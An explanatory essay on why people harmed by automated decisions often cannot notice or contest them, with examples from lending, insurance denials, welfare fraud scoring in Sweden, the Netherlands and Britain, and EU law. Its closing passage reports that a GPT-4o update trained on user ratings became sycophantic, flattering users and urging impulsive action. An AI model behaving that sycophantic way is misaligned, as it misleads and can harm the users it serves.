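# Harms that affected people cannot notice, and the limits they set on correcting AI systems through individual challenges

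## How a complaint is supposed to correct an AI system's objective

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision that an automated system has made about them. Lenders, employers, schools and insurers use such systems to score and sort people, and some governments have responded by giving people a right to challenge the decisions. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that automate decisions about people to let those people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Australia's AI Ethics Framework lists contestability among its eight principles, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

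The right to challenge a decision protects the person who uses it. It may also help everyone else the system judges, because a successful challenge is evidence about the system. If enough people show that a system refused them wrongly, its operator can look for the cause, which may be the goal that developers gave the system rather than a mistake in any one person's case. The operator can then use complaints to correct that goal as well as the individual decisions. This depends on somebody noticing the harm, and people have little or no chance of noticing many of the harms they suffer.

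### A lender's scoring model

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It trains a model on the records of past borrowers to predict how new applicants will behave, and approves anyone whose score clears a threshold. An AI system's objective is whatever its developers build or train it to maximise, such as clicks, user ratings or, for the bank's model, the accuracy of a prediction. Ideally the model would predict full repayment, but that takes five years to observe on a five-year loan. The developers instead train it to predict whether a borrower will miss a payment in the first twelve months. This is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the bank cares about.

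The proxy and the real target agree for most borrowers but differ for people with uneven incomes. For example, a roofer who earns most of her money between April and October will probably be late with her February instalment, catch up in May and repay the whole loan. Suppose 95 in 100 applicants like her repay in full, but only 60 in 100 get through the first year without a missed payment. With a threshold of 90%, a bank that could estimate full repayment would approve her. This bank's model estimates her chance of getting through the first year without a missed payment, so it gives her 60% and the bank refuses her. The model correctly predicts what its developers trained it to predict, but its objective is misspecified. The objective differs from what the bank and its customers want, so pursuing it well still does harm.

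Misspecified objectives of this kind are fairly common in practice. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) mentions health costs as a poor proxy for health needs, a school's past results as a poor guide to one pupil's grades, and a defendant's recent criminal history as a measure of reoffending risk that penalises people from heavily policed communities.

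The roofer is an affected person, meaning anyone whose interests the decision changes. So is the apprentice she would have hired with the van that the loan was to pay for, though the bank never hears of him. If she demands that the bank review or reverse her refusal, she makes an individual challenge. For that challenge to end in a better objective, six things have to happen:

1. The decision harms someone. The roofer goes without the loan, or borrows elsewhere at a higher rate.
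2. She notices. She knows that the bank has refused her and counts the refusal as a loss.
3. She blames the system, and does not put the refusal down to her own income or to bad luck.
4. She complains to the bank.
5. She wins. A loan officer looks at ten years of settled debts and approves the loan.
6. The bank infers that the objective is wrong and changes it.

The roofer's successful complaint doesn't force the bank to change the objective. The loan officer can approve her by hand and leave the score alone. If the bank does investigate, it will most naturally check whether the model's prediction came true. She misses her payment in February, so by that check the model was right, and the bank files her case as an exception. The bank will reconsider the objective only if someone asks whether a missed payment in the first year is the right thing to predict, and one complaint is unlikely to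 prompt that question.

### Naming, blaming, claiming

Sociologists of law described the early part of this path before anyone applied it to software. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) criticised their field for studying courts and officials while neglecting how disputes begin. They divided the process into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming happens when a person says to herself that an experience has injured her. Blaming happens when she attributes the injury to the fault of another person or organisation, which turns it into a grievance. She must feel wronged and believe that something might be done, so a complaint about the weather does not count. Claiming happens when she takes the grievance to whoever she holds responsible and asks for a remedy. If that party rejects the claim, in whole or in part, there is a dispute.

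Before an injury is named, it is what they call an "unperceived injurious experience", an injury to someone who does not know of it. Their main example is a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, where some people have developed cancer from the exposure but do not yet know it. They cannot blame the testers, let alone claim against them. In a version with numbers, 30% of a group exposed to a given dose of radiation will develop cancer, and a researcher finds that only 10% of the group know they have it. Two thirds of the victims are then missing from any count of complaints before any of them has considered whether complaining is worth the trouble. The 30% comes from what is known about the dose, and a survey of the residents could not have supplied it.

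People can come to see a condition as an injury when their expectations change. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem, though their lungs were no worse than before. Similarly, complaints about an AI system might rise sharply after a newspaper story or a lawsuit even if the system has not changed.

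Felstiner and colleagues thought that naming might be the critical step, and that the amount of disputing in a society may depend more on what people first perceive as an injury than on any later decision. They acknowledged that this conjecture is hard to test. To learn why some shipyard workers perceive their asbestosis and others do not, a researcher has to distinguish workers who are sick without knowing it from those who are healthy, but asking people about their symptoms changes what they perceive. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by using documents. They can identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts, whether or not the buyers objected, and an auditor with access to a bank's files can do much the same.

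They also concluded that waiving court costs, setting up small claims courts and providing legal services help only people who have already turned an experience into a dispute. If class, education and social position decide who gets that far, as they suspected, such help may widen the inequality it is meant to reduce. An appeal button or a free human review of an automated decision likewise helps only people who already think something has gone wrong.

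A person can challenge an automated decision only if four conditions hold. She has to know that there was a decision and experience its result as bad. She also needs a benchmark for how the system should have treated her, such as a rule, a comparable case or a past result. The loss has to be large enough, and reach her early enough, for her to act on it. The roofer meets all four, since the bank writes to her, she wanted the money, she has her record of settled debts, and she learns of the refusal at once. She would not have complained if the bank had used its score to choose whom to send an offer, because she would not have known that there was anything to contest. She also would not have complained if the model had wrongly approved her for a loan beyond her means, because she would have been pleased. The next sections take the conditions in turn, with two on the benchmark, which can be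 missing because the harm shows only across many decisions or because the better outcome never happened.

### How many complaints an error produces

The number of complaints that reach an operator is a product of three quantities:

complaints = people harmed × share who notice × share of those who complain

Suppose one in ten people who notice a harm complain about it. An error that harms 1,000 people, half of whom notice, yields 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 complaints. An error that harms 10,000 people, of whom 0.1% notice, yields 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 complaint. If each person is harmed equally, the larger error does ten times the damage but produces a fiftieth of the complaints. An operator who ranks faults by the number of complaints will repair the smaller error and may never investigate the larger one.

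Multiplying the two shares gives the reporting rate, the proportion of harmed people who submit a complaint. It is 5% for the smaller error and 0.01% for the larger. If the operator made complaining so easy that everyone who noticed the harm complained, complaints about the smaller error would rise from 50 to 500, and complaints about the larger from 1 to 10. If instead half of the 10,000 people harmed by the larger error noticed it, and only one in ten of them complained as before, there would be 500 complaints about that error. Most potential complaints about the larger error are lost because people don't notice the harm, and a better complaints process cannot recover them.

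The formula is a simplification. It leaves out complaints from people the system has not harmed, and it includes blaming in the last term, so someone who notices a loss and blames her own failings counts as a person who did not complain. It is also easy to use for estimating complaints from harm, but not for estimating harm from complaints. A single complaint could come from the error that harms 10,000 people, or from one that harms ten people who all notice. How much an operator can infer from the pattern of complaints, rather than their number, is a statistical question covered later.

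### Losses after people notice

Miller and Sarat (1980) tried to measure the later losses. Their paper, *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, appeared in the same journal issue as the "naming, blaming, claiming" paper. In January 1980, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 randomly selected households in each of five US federal court districts and asked about 33 types of problem over the previous three years, mostly with at least $1,000 at stake. About 40% of households reported at least one grievance. The table follows 1,000 grievances through the later stages, for all types of problem together, for discrimination, and for torts (accidents and other injuries to people or property).

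| Per 1,000 grievances | All types | Discrimination | Torts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims made to the other party | 718 | 294 | 857 |
| Disputes (claim rejected or resisted) | 449 | 216 | 201 |
| Lawyer used | 103 | 29 | 116 |
| Court filing | 50 | 8 | 38 |

Americans with a substantial grievance usually did something about it, except when the grievance was discrimination. Of the people with a discrimination grievance, 26.6% had complained without asking for anything. Miller and Sarat suggested several reasons for the exception. Someone who believes an employer or landlord has turned her away unfairly may find it easier to keep looking than to fight for a job or home she no longer wants. She may also fear being called a troublemaker, or be unsure whether what happened to her legally counts as discrimination.

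These figures, however, count only grievances, which means that people had already noticed a harm and blamed somebody for it. Miller and Sarat acknowledged that a survey looking back over three years could not separate the noticing from the blaming. They also had no baseline of harmful events against which to judge whether the number of grievances was high or low. If an employer rejected someone because of her race and she took it for ordinary bad luck, the rejection was not counted among the 1,000 grievances. In the formula's terms, the survey estimates the share of people who complain once they have noticed a harm, but not the share who notice. The 29% claiming rate for discrimination therefore leaves out an unknown number of people who never noticed it.

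In US health insurance, nearly everyone who is refused care notices. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans. They often require prior authorisation, which is the insurer's agreement to pay before treatment takes place. When a plan refuses, the loss is immediate, and the doctor's order for the care provides a strong benchmark for judging the refusal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials (roughly 470,000), and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed ones (roughly 380,000). Nobody appealed the remaining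 3.6 million or so. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but these totals include all denials, whether or not AI was involved.

Because patients almost always notice a denial, the fall from 100% to 11.5% happens almost entirely at the later stages. Part of the fall occurs because many patients do not know that they can appeal, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) includes these survey figures and covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal insurance exchange. Customers with these plans appealed fewer than 1% of some 85 million denied claims for care they had already received,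 and insurers upheld 66% of the denials that customers appealed. Appeals therefore often succeed for some kinds of denial but not for others.

The newest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which collected the numbers that a new federal rule requires insurers to post on their websites. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that were appealed. The newer data leave out smaller insurers and appeals on urgent requests, so the drop from 81% to 67% is not good evidence of a change in behaviour. They also contain no appeal rate. The rule requires percentages but not the counts behind them, so anyone hoping to learn from complaints may be unable to tell whether an insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals rejected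 every appeal or received none.

The data do not show that most of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were also wrong, since people with strong cases probably appeal more often than people with weak ones. Reversal rates also vary with the kind of care. A federal inspector general's review of the 19 largest Medicare Advantage companies, summarised in HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026), found that plans overturned 36% of challenged denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation facilities. The investigators said they could not determine from the data how many of the denials were inappropriate.

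### What a reversal corrects

Even a reversal may have little to do with the objective. KFF points out that an insurer may overturn a denial because the first request lacked a document. An executive at Duly Health and Care, an Illinois medical group, estimated that about 60% of the appeals her practice won were of this kind, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in the HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (2026). If this one practice's estimate holds more widely, an insurer that looks into its reversals will mostly find missing paperwork and will sensibly improve its forms, without correcting any fault in its standard for necessary care.

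Recent academic work on contestability also mostly goes no further than the individual decision. Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a layperson can use as a basis for demanding that a past, unfavourable decision be revoked. Revocation covers review, correction or a rerun of the procedure, and the information need only show a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. They call their account narrow and contrast it with a broader one from Alfrink and colleagues, for whom contestability protects people against fallible and unjust systems through a continuing procedural relationship with the humans in control. Huang and Grote treat the question of whether the model as a whole is fit for use separately, as a matter of justification, and assign it to experts, because what a population needs to know about a model differs from what one applicant needs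 to fight one refusal. On their account, the applicant still has the demanding task of detecting the error in her own case.

Freiesleben and colleagues define their terms formally, which makes the limits easier to see. Let y be the fact the decision maker wants to know. For a loan, y = 1 if the applicant will repay and y = 0 if she will not. The normatively correct decision is y. The bank cannot observe y, so the epistemically correct decision is to approve when p(x), the probability that an applicant with features x will repay, is above a threshold τ. The actual decision uses a model's estimate of p and the data the bank holds, which may be inaccurate. A person can contest the actual decision when it differs from either of the correct ones. The paper names three kinds of evidence that warrant a reversal: equally good models that disagree about her, false information in her file, and facts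 about her that the model ignored and that would overturn the result.

The roofer's settled debts are evidence of that last kind if the bank still takes y to mean full repayment. She can then win her challenge by holding the bank to its own aim. If the bank now takes y to mean a clean first year, y is 0 for her, the refusal is correct by both standards, and her record of repayment is irrelevant. She could still argue that the bank has the wrong aim. Freiesleben and colleagues grant that people may contest a decision maker's principles, but they leave such disputes out of their framework to concentrate on prediction errors. Within that framework, a challenge can succeed only if the decision missed the bank's own target.

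## Decisions that people do not know were made about them

The roofer could complain because the bank wrote to tell her of its refusal. People are never told about many automated decisions that affect them. Some decisions exclude a person from something she did not know was on offer, as when a platform never shows her a job advertisement (covered in a later section). Others are made early in a longer process, and the person hears only about the last step.

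### One claim through five steps

Agencies that pay benefits often score claims for the risk of fraud. Suppose a care worker claims an allowance for six days at home with a sick child. Her claim might pass through these steps:

1. Data. The agency takes her income, address and past claims from its records.
2. Score. A model trained on past investigations estimates a 31% chance that a check of her claim would find a mistake.
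3. Ranking. Software sorts the week's 20,000 claims by score, and hers comes 96th.
4. Threshold. The agency has enough investigators for 100 claims, so it selects the top 100.
5. Officer. An investigator writes to ask for proof that the child missed nursery, and holds the payment until she replies.

She sees only the letter, which she could easily take for a random check. Four weeks later the investigator accepts her evidence and pays her in full. That decision is correct, so she has nothing to appeal. If she complains about the delay, the agency can truthfully answer that it was waiting for her documents.

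Earlier choices delayed her payment by four weeks. Perhaps past investigators concentrated on low-paid workers, so the records contain more of those workers' mistakes and the model gives them higher scores. The agency set the threshold according to staffing, and with room for 90 checks instead of 100, it would have paid her at once. The model was trained to predict which checks will find a mistake, as a proxy for fraud, so it treats a parent who mixes up two dates like one who invents a sick child. She could argue against any of these choices if she knew about them.

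### How small differences multiply

A process with several steps can also treat two groups almost alike at each step and very differently overall. US employment law has a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact, which is a worse outcome for one group under a rule that looks neutral. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If an employer selects applicants from one group at less than four fifths (80%) of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of disparate impact. For example, an employer that hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants has a ratio of 75%, which is below the threshold. The rule only prompts a closer look, because a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and an employer can defend a larger one by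 showing that its test measures something the job requires.

Suppose an employer selects staff in four stages, using a CV filter, an online test, a scored video interview and a manager's decision. 10,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply. At each stage, 80% of the remaining applicants from group A pass, compared with 72% from group B, so B's pass rate is 90% of A's.

| After stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | B's pass rate at this stage, relative to A's | B's overall pass rate, relative to A's |
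|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV filter | 8,000 | 7,200 | 90% | 90% |
| Online test | 6,400 | 5,184 | 90% | 81% |
| Video interview | 5,120 | 3,732 | 90% | 73% |
| Manager | 4,096 | 2,687 | 90% | 66% |

Each stage meets the 80% rule on its own, but the cumulative ratio falls below 80% from the third stage on. The overall ratio is the product of the stage ratios, here 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656. This holds whether or not the stages are independent, as long as each ratio counts only the people who reached that stage. To keep the overall ratio at 80%, four equal stages would each need a ratio of about 94.6%. A later stage that favours group B would raise the overall ratio.

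The guidelines deal with this by applying the comparison to the whole process first, and to the separate stages only if the whole process fails it. This requires someone to have counts from the start and end of the process. If a software vendor runs the CV filter and the employer keeps records only from the interview onwards, each can honestly report a small gap. A rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection and has no rates to compare.

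The rule can also miss large differences in rare penalties if it is used to compare the shares of people who avoid the penalty. Suppose an agency investigates 1% of one group's claims and 0.4% of another's. The first group's claims are 2.5 times as likely to be investigated, but the shares not investigated are 99.0% and 99.6%, a ratio of over 99%, which passes easily. Anyone testing a fraud score therefore has to compare the rates at which it flags each group.

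### Sweden's fraud score

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, began using machine learning to score applicants in 2013, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The best evidence concerns the temporary parental allowance, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child.

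Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, found that people did not know the algorithm had flagged them. Investigations delayed payments and left some parents without money for basic needs. Over three years, the agency rejected nearly all of the journalists' freedom-of-information requests, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters. It would not say how many people the algorithm had flagged.

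The bias came to light through an inspection in 2018, when the agency's supervisory body, ISF, analysed a set of cases and concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the finding. The journalists later asked for and received the data from ISF, although the agency had refused to provide them. The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and records whether each investigation found a mistake. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases indicate how often each group makes mistakes when no model has chosen whom to check.

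Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* sets out the comparisons. "Foreign background" means that the person or both of their parents were born abroad. Each figure in the table is the first group's rate divided by the second's.

| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Flagged despite having made no mistake | Flags that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
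| Foreign and Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The agency could partly defend the model with the figures in the last column. When the model flagged someone of foreign background, the investigation found a mistake 1.2 times as often as it did for someone of Swedish background, so those flags were more reliable. This defence fails for women, because their flags were less reliable than men's and they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. It is also weak for parents of foreign background who filled in the form correctly, because they were still 2.4 times as likely to be investigated needlessly as parents of Swedish background who did the same. The figures come from a single year, and the agency has refused to release newer ones.

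The agency also designed its own fairness test. The first step compares each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selects. A group fails this step if its share doubles or halves, or changes by more than 30 percentage points. Suppose people of foreign background make up 25% of the random sample and 45% of the model's selections. They pass, because their share is 1.8 times as large and 20 points higher. But the model selects them at 1.8 times the average rate and everyone else at 0.73 times (55/75), so they are about 2.5 times as likely as others to face an investigation. Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the test, and only university graduates failed the first step, because their share had halved. All the groups passed the second step, which compares a group's share of the selections with its share of the mistakes found. Under its own test, the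 agency could have left the model unchanged, but it is unclear whether it ever used the test.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' calculations. It replied that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But even if the investigators are perfectly even-handed and every innocent family they check waits four weeks for its money, innocent families of foreign background will still wait 2.4 times as often, because approving a claim does not undo the delay caused by selecting it.

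A fair investigation would not reveal how the agency defined fraud either. The agency estimated that it lost SEK 800 million a year to parents who deliberately cheated on this allowance. It based the estimate on a random sample of applications and counted any with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without investigating intent. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. A four-day cut-off would have reduced the share to just over 6%. The 2017 data do not separate mistakes from fraud either. A parent who cleared up a two-day error would have had no reason to ask how the agency classified it.

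Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), lists the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons for the inquiry and mentions no individual complaint. The agency stopped using the model during the inquiry. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case that November because the processing had ended, so nobody has ruled on whether the processing was lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI law, and that it had no plans to bring the model back because it now receives absence data from employers.

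The agency still selects claims for fraud investigation elsewhere in its work. In its February 2026 consultation response, *Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (2026), Försäkringskassan reported using selection profiles in several benefits and supported a clearer legal basis for them. Its March report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), lists a risk profile already in use for sickness benefit and a pilot aimed at a small group that the agency believes is responsible for most deliberate overpayments. In the same report, the agency accepts that people can appeal only if it explains its reasons clearly. An explanation of why it refused a claim would not normally cover why it chose to investigate that claim.

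### Dutch and British cases

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, unlike the Swedish case, the families knew that something had happened to them. The tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded money back. Its scoring system treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit, as O’Sullivan (2026) describes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*. He adds that people flagged by such systems rarely have access to the score, let alone the data behind it.

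Parents therefore challenged the repayment demands rather than the score, and the courts mostly upheld those demands until the highest administrative court changed its position in 2019. The Dutch data protection authority investigated the use of nationality and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021, after the administration had stopped using the model. Thousands of people had noticed a severe loss, but their appeals did not lead to a correction of the score because the repayment demand was the only decision they could see.

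Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients for fraud from 2017 until 2021, when it suspended the system after criticism from auditors. Lighthouse Reports (2023), working with the magazine WIRED, built a public demonstration using the city's algorithm. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told the journalists that the system was essentially "random guessing". If she is right, people were selected for checks almost at random, although the selections were presented as predictions. A resident called in for questioning could not have discovered this from her own case, since even a good model sometimes flags honest people.

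In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions assessed a model that selected Universal Credit payments for fraud checks. It found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality. Computer Weekly reported that the public learned of the assessment through a freedom-of-information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The department is now testing a model that selects claims for wider reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency*. Staff will make the decisions, and some of the selection criteria will stay confidential. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error.

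### What notice EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires some notice. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation that obtains someone's personal data must tell her, without being asked, if it will use the data for automated decisions covered by Article 22, and must give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets her request the same information later. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on her, so an agency can argue that it does not have to provide any of this when an officer takes the final decision. Article 23 also allows member states to restrict these rights by law for purposes that include social security.

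In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice weakened the first argument. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had ruled otherwise, neither company would have owed her an explanation, because the lender does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score and SCHUFA would not count as making the decision.

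In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, so she could understand which of her data had been used and how. A formula alone does not meet that standard, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might. A company that claims a trade secret has to submit the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access.

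Under SCHUFA, selecting a family for investigation might itself count as a decision, at least where a high fraud score triggers the investigation automatically and the investigation holds up the family's income. This remains unsettled for the Swedish agency because IMY closed its case. The question has come up again in IMY's inspection of the Swedish employment service, which uses a statistical tool to help decide which jobseekers can join a support programme. According to Dagens PS's *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*, IMY will examine whether the tool in effect decides without real human review. It will also examine how the service informs jobseekers, according to Omni's *Arbetsförmedlingens AI-system ska granskas*.

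Both claimants before the Court knew that a company had turned them down, which gave them a reason to request an explanation. The Swedish parents saw only a delayed payment and had no reason to suspect that they had been scored. A right to information on request is of little use to them unless the agency first accepts that Articles 13 and 14 require it to tell them about the score.

The EU's AI Act goes further on this point. Article 26(11) requires organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to inform people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them, so the duty applies even when an officer is involved. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, though an agency might still argue that choosing whom to investigate is a different activity. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the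 system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start of Article 26(11) to 2 December 2027. Article 86 relies on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so people probably cannot use it before then either.

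The GDPR also requires notice only to people whose data an organisation processes. In *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?*, Lawrence-Archer and Naik (2023) imagine that London's police allocate patrols with a tool that uses only anonymised crime and arrest statistics. The tool sends more patrols to districts with many past arrests, where officers then stop and search more people. No resident is a "data subject", so none has a right under the GDPR to learn of the tool or challenge it. The residents could bring a public law or discrimination claim, but they would need evidence that is hard to get. The apprentice whom the roofer would have hired is in a similar position, since the bank holds no data about him.

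### What notice would change

One apparent remedy is for agencies to tell people about these decisions. Agencies mainly object that fraudsters would exploit the information. That risk may justify keeping a model's exact criteria secret, but it is a weak reason to hide that the model exists. It is an even weaker reason to withhold results by sex or country of birth, since applicants cannot change either to escape a check. Lighthouse Reports asked the Swedish agency how publishing such results would help anyone evade investigation, and the agency declined to explain.

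If the care worker's letter includes the sentence "A computer model selected your claim for this check," she meets the first of the four conditions for a challenge. She still needs a result she counts as bad, a benchmark and a loss worth acting on.

Her only loss was a four-week wait before the agency paid her, so she may decide that a complaint is not worth an evening's work. Others lose more. Amnesty International reports that people whom the Swedish system wrongly flagged did complain of delays and legal hurdles in getting their money. But an agency can settle a complaint about delay by paying.

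The benchmark is harder to supply. Neither the letter nor the investigator's finding that she made no mistake tells her whether the model was right to select her, because a sound model would also flag some honest parents. She would need to know how often it flags honest parents like her and how often it flags others. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Am I Being Treated Fairly?*, point out that people subject to automated decisions cannot check this independently and have to trust the organisation. They compare this to taking a prescribed drug, where trust is reasonable because the drug has met set standards and the prescriber is accountable. Automated decisions still lack established oversight of that kind. An organisation may even have adjusted a person's result to equalise the rates between groups, and the person could not detect that unless the organisation told them.

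People who know about a decision may still need help to challenge it. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) draws on interviews about land deeds in rural India and affordable housing in the United States, where officials decided without algorithms. It concludes that clear information was necessary for contesting a decision but not sufficient, and that people relied heavily on charity workers, lawyers and neighbours to see a challenge through. Challenging an algorithm's decision is unlikely to be easier.

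The other study, the Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026), audited seven Swedish agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency and the police. It found them well prepared to act on complaints of ethnic discrimination but poor at looking for it themselves. None of the complaints about agency decisions that reached the Equality Ombudsman, the public body that enforces discrimination law, had any consequences for the agency concerned. Some of the complaints may have been mistaken, and the law does not cover many agency decisions, but the auditors also noted that complainants often lacked evidence. The Ombudsman had focused on encouraging people at risk of discrimination to complain, and had cut back its training for agencies. The Audit Office advised the Ombudsman to consider acting even when no individual has come forward as the injured party.

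Telling every flagged parent about the score would still help in one way, because a union or newspaper could then collect a few hundred cases and compare them, which no parent could do alone. But that sample would include only people the model had flagged, and the Swedish model was also more likely to miss mistakes by men, graduates and people with above-median incomes. A well-paid father who had claimed two days too many, and whose mistake the model missed, would have received his money on time. He would have had no reason to complain, even if the agency had told him that a model had cleared his claim.

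## Errors that satisfy the person who could complain

People challenge a decision only when its result seems bad to them, and a wrong result can be welcome, as it was for the father who was paid for two days too many. Sometimes the error benefits the person and harms somebody else. It can also harm the same person it pleases, as when a chatbot praises a reckless plan. Some systems even change the opinions their users rely on to judge them.

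### Errors in a person's favour

Suppose a licensing agency uses a model to decide which of 1,000 older drivers see well enough to keep their licences. Half of them do. The model wrongly refuses 50 drivers with good eyesight and wrongly approves 50 with poor eyesight. If 40% of the wrongly refused drivers appeal and win, the agency learns of 20 errors, all of them refusals. The 50 drivers it wrongly approved are glad to keep driving. Much of the harm from those approvals falls on other road users, who never hear of the decision. A pedestrian hit by one of these drivers three years later would struggle to connect the crash with a licence renewal.

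An agency that learns about its model only from appeals will conclude that the model is too strict, and the obvious fix is to lower the pass mark. The table shows the results of lowering it three times, by a quarter of a standard deviation each time. It assumes that the scores of drivers with good and poor eyesight form two bell curves of equal width, and that 40% of wrongly refused drivers continue to appeal and win.

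| Pass mark | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | All errors | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Lowered once | 31 | 76 | 107 | 12 |
| Lowered twice | 19 | 109 | 128 | 8 |
| Lowered three times | 11 | 149 | 160 | 4 |

Successful appeals fall by 80% while total errors rise by 60%. The agency sees only the appeals, so each change looks like an improvement.

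A lower pass mark may still be the right policy. Losing a licence can cut an older person off from shops and friends, and an agency might reasonably accept several wrong approvals to prevent one wrong refusal. But it would need to know how many wrong approvals it was accepting, which it cannot work out from appeals. Appeals would also push the pass mark down by the same amount however much harm the wrong approvals caused.

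Some operators have other evidence that stops the drift. A bank that approves too many bad loans loses money when borrowers default, so it learns of errors that its customers do not report. In a lawsuit, a ruling that wrongly favours a tenant harms a landlord, who can appeal. The drift is most likely where the operator neither suffers from wrong approvals nor hears from anyone who does, as with undeserved driving licences or inflated exam marks. Such an operator could review a sample of the approvals that nobody challenged, a method covered in a later section.

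If the number of approvals is fixed, as with 100 places on a nursing course, the operator cannot become more lenient overall. A wrong admission takes a place from another applicant. She knows that the college refused her, but her own file may contain no error to correct on appeal. The error is in the file of the person admitted instead, which she will never see.

People may also be less likely to contest a refusal when an AI system makes it. In the first four studies of *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer when it came from AI than from a human, and were more willing to accept it. An agency that replaces its officers with a model might therefore receive fewer appeals without making fewer mistakes.

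### What OpenAI's user ratings missed

Chatbot developers use people's satisfaction as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are one of these signals, the model is trained partly to win approval, which serves as a proxy for whether the response helped. People approve of helpful responses, but they also approve of responses that flatter them or agree with them too readily. Researchers call the tendency to give such responses sycophancy.

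On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

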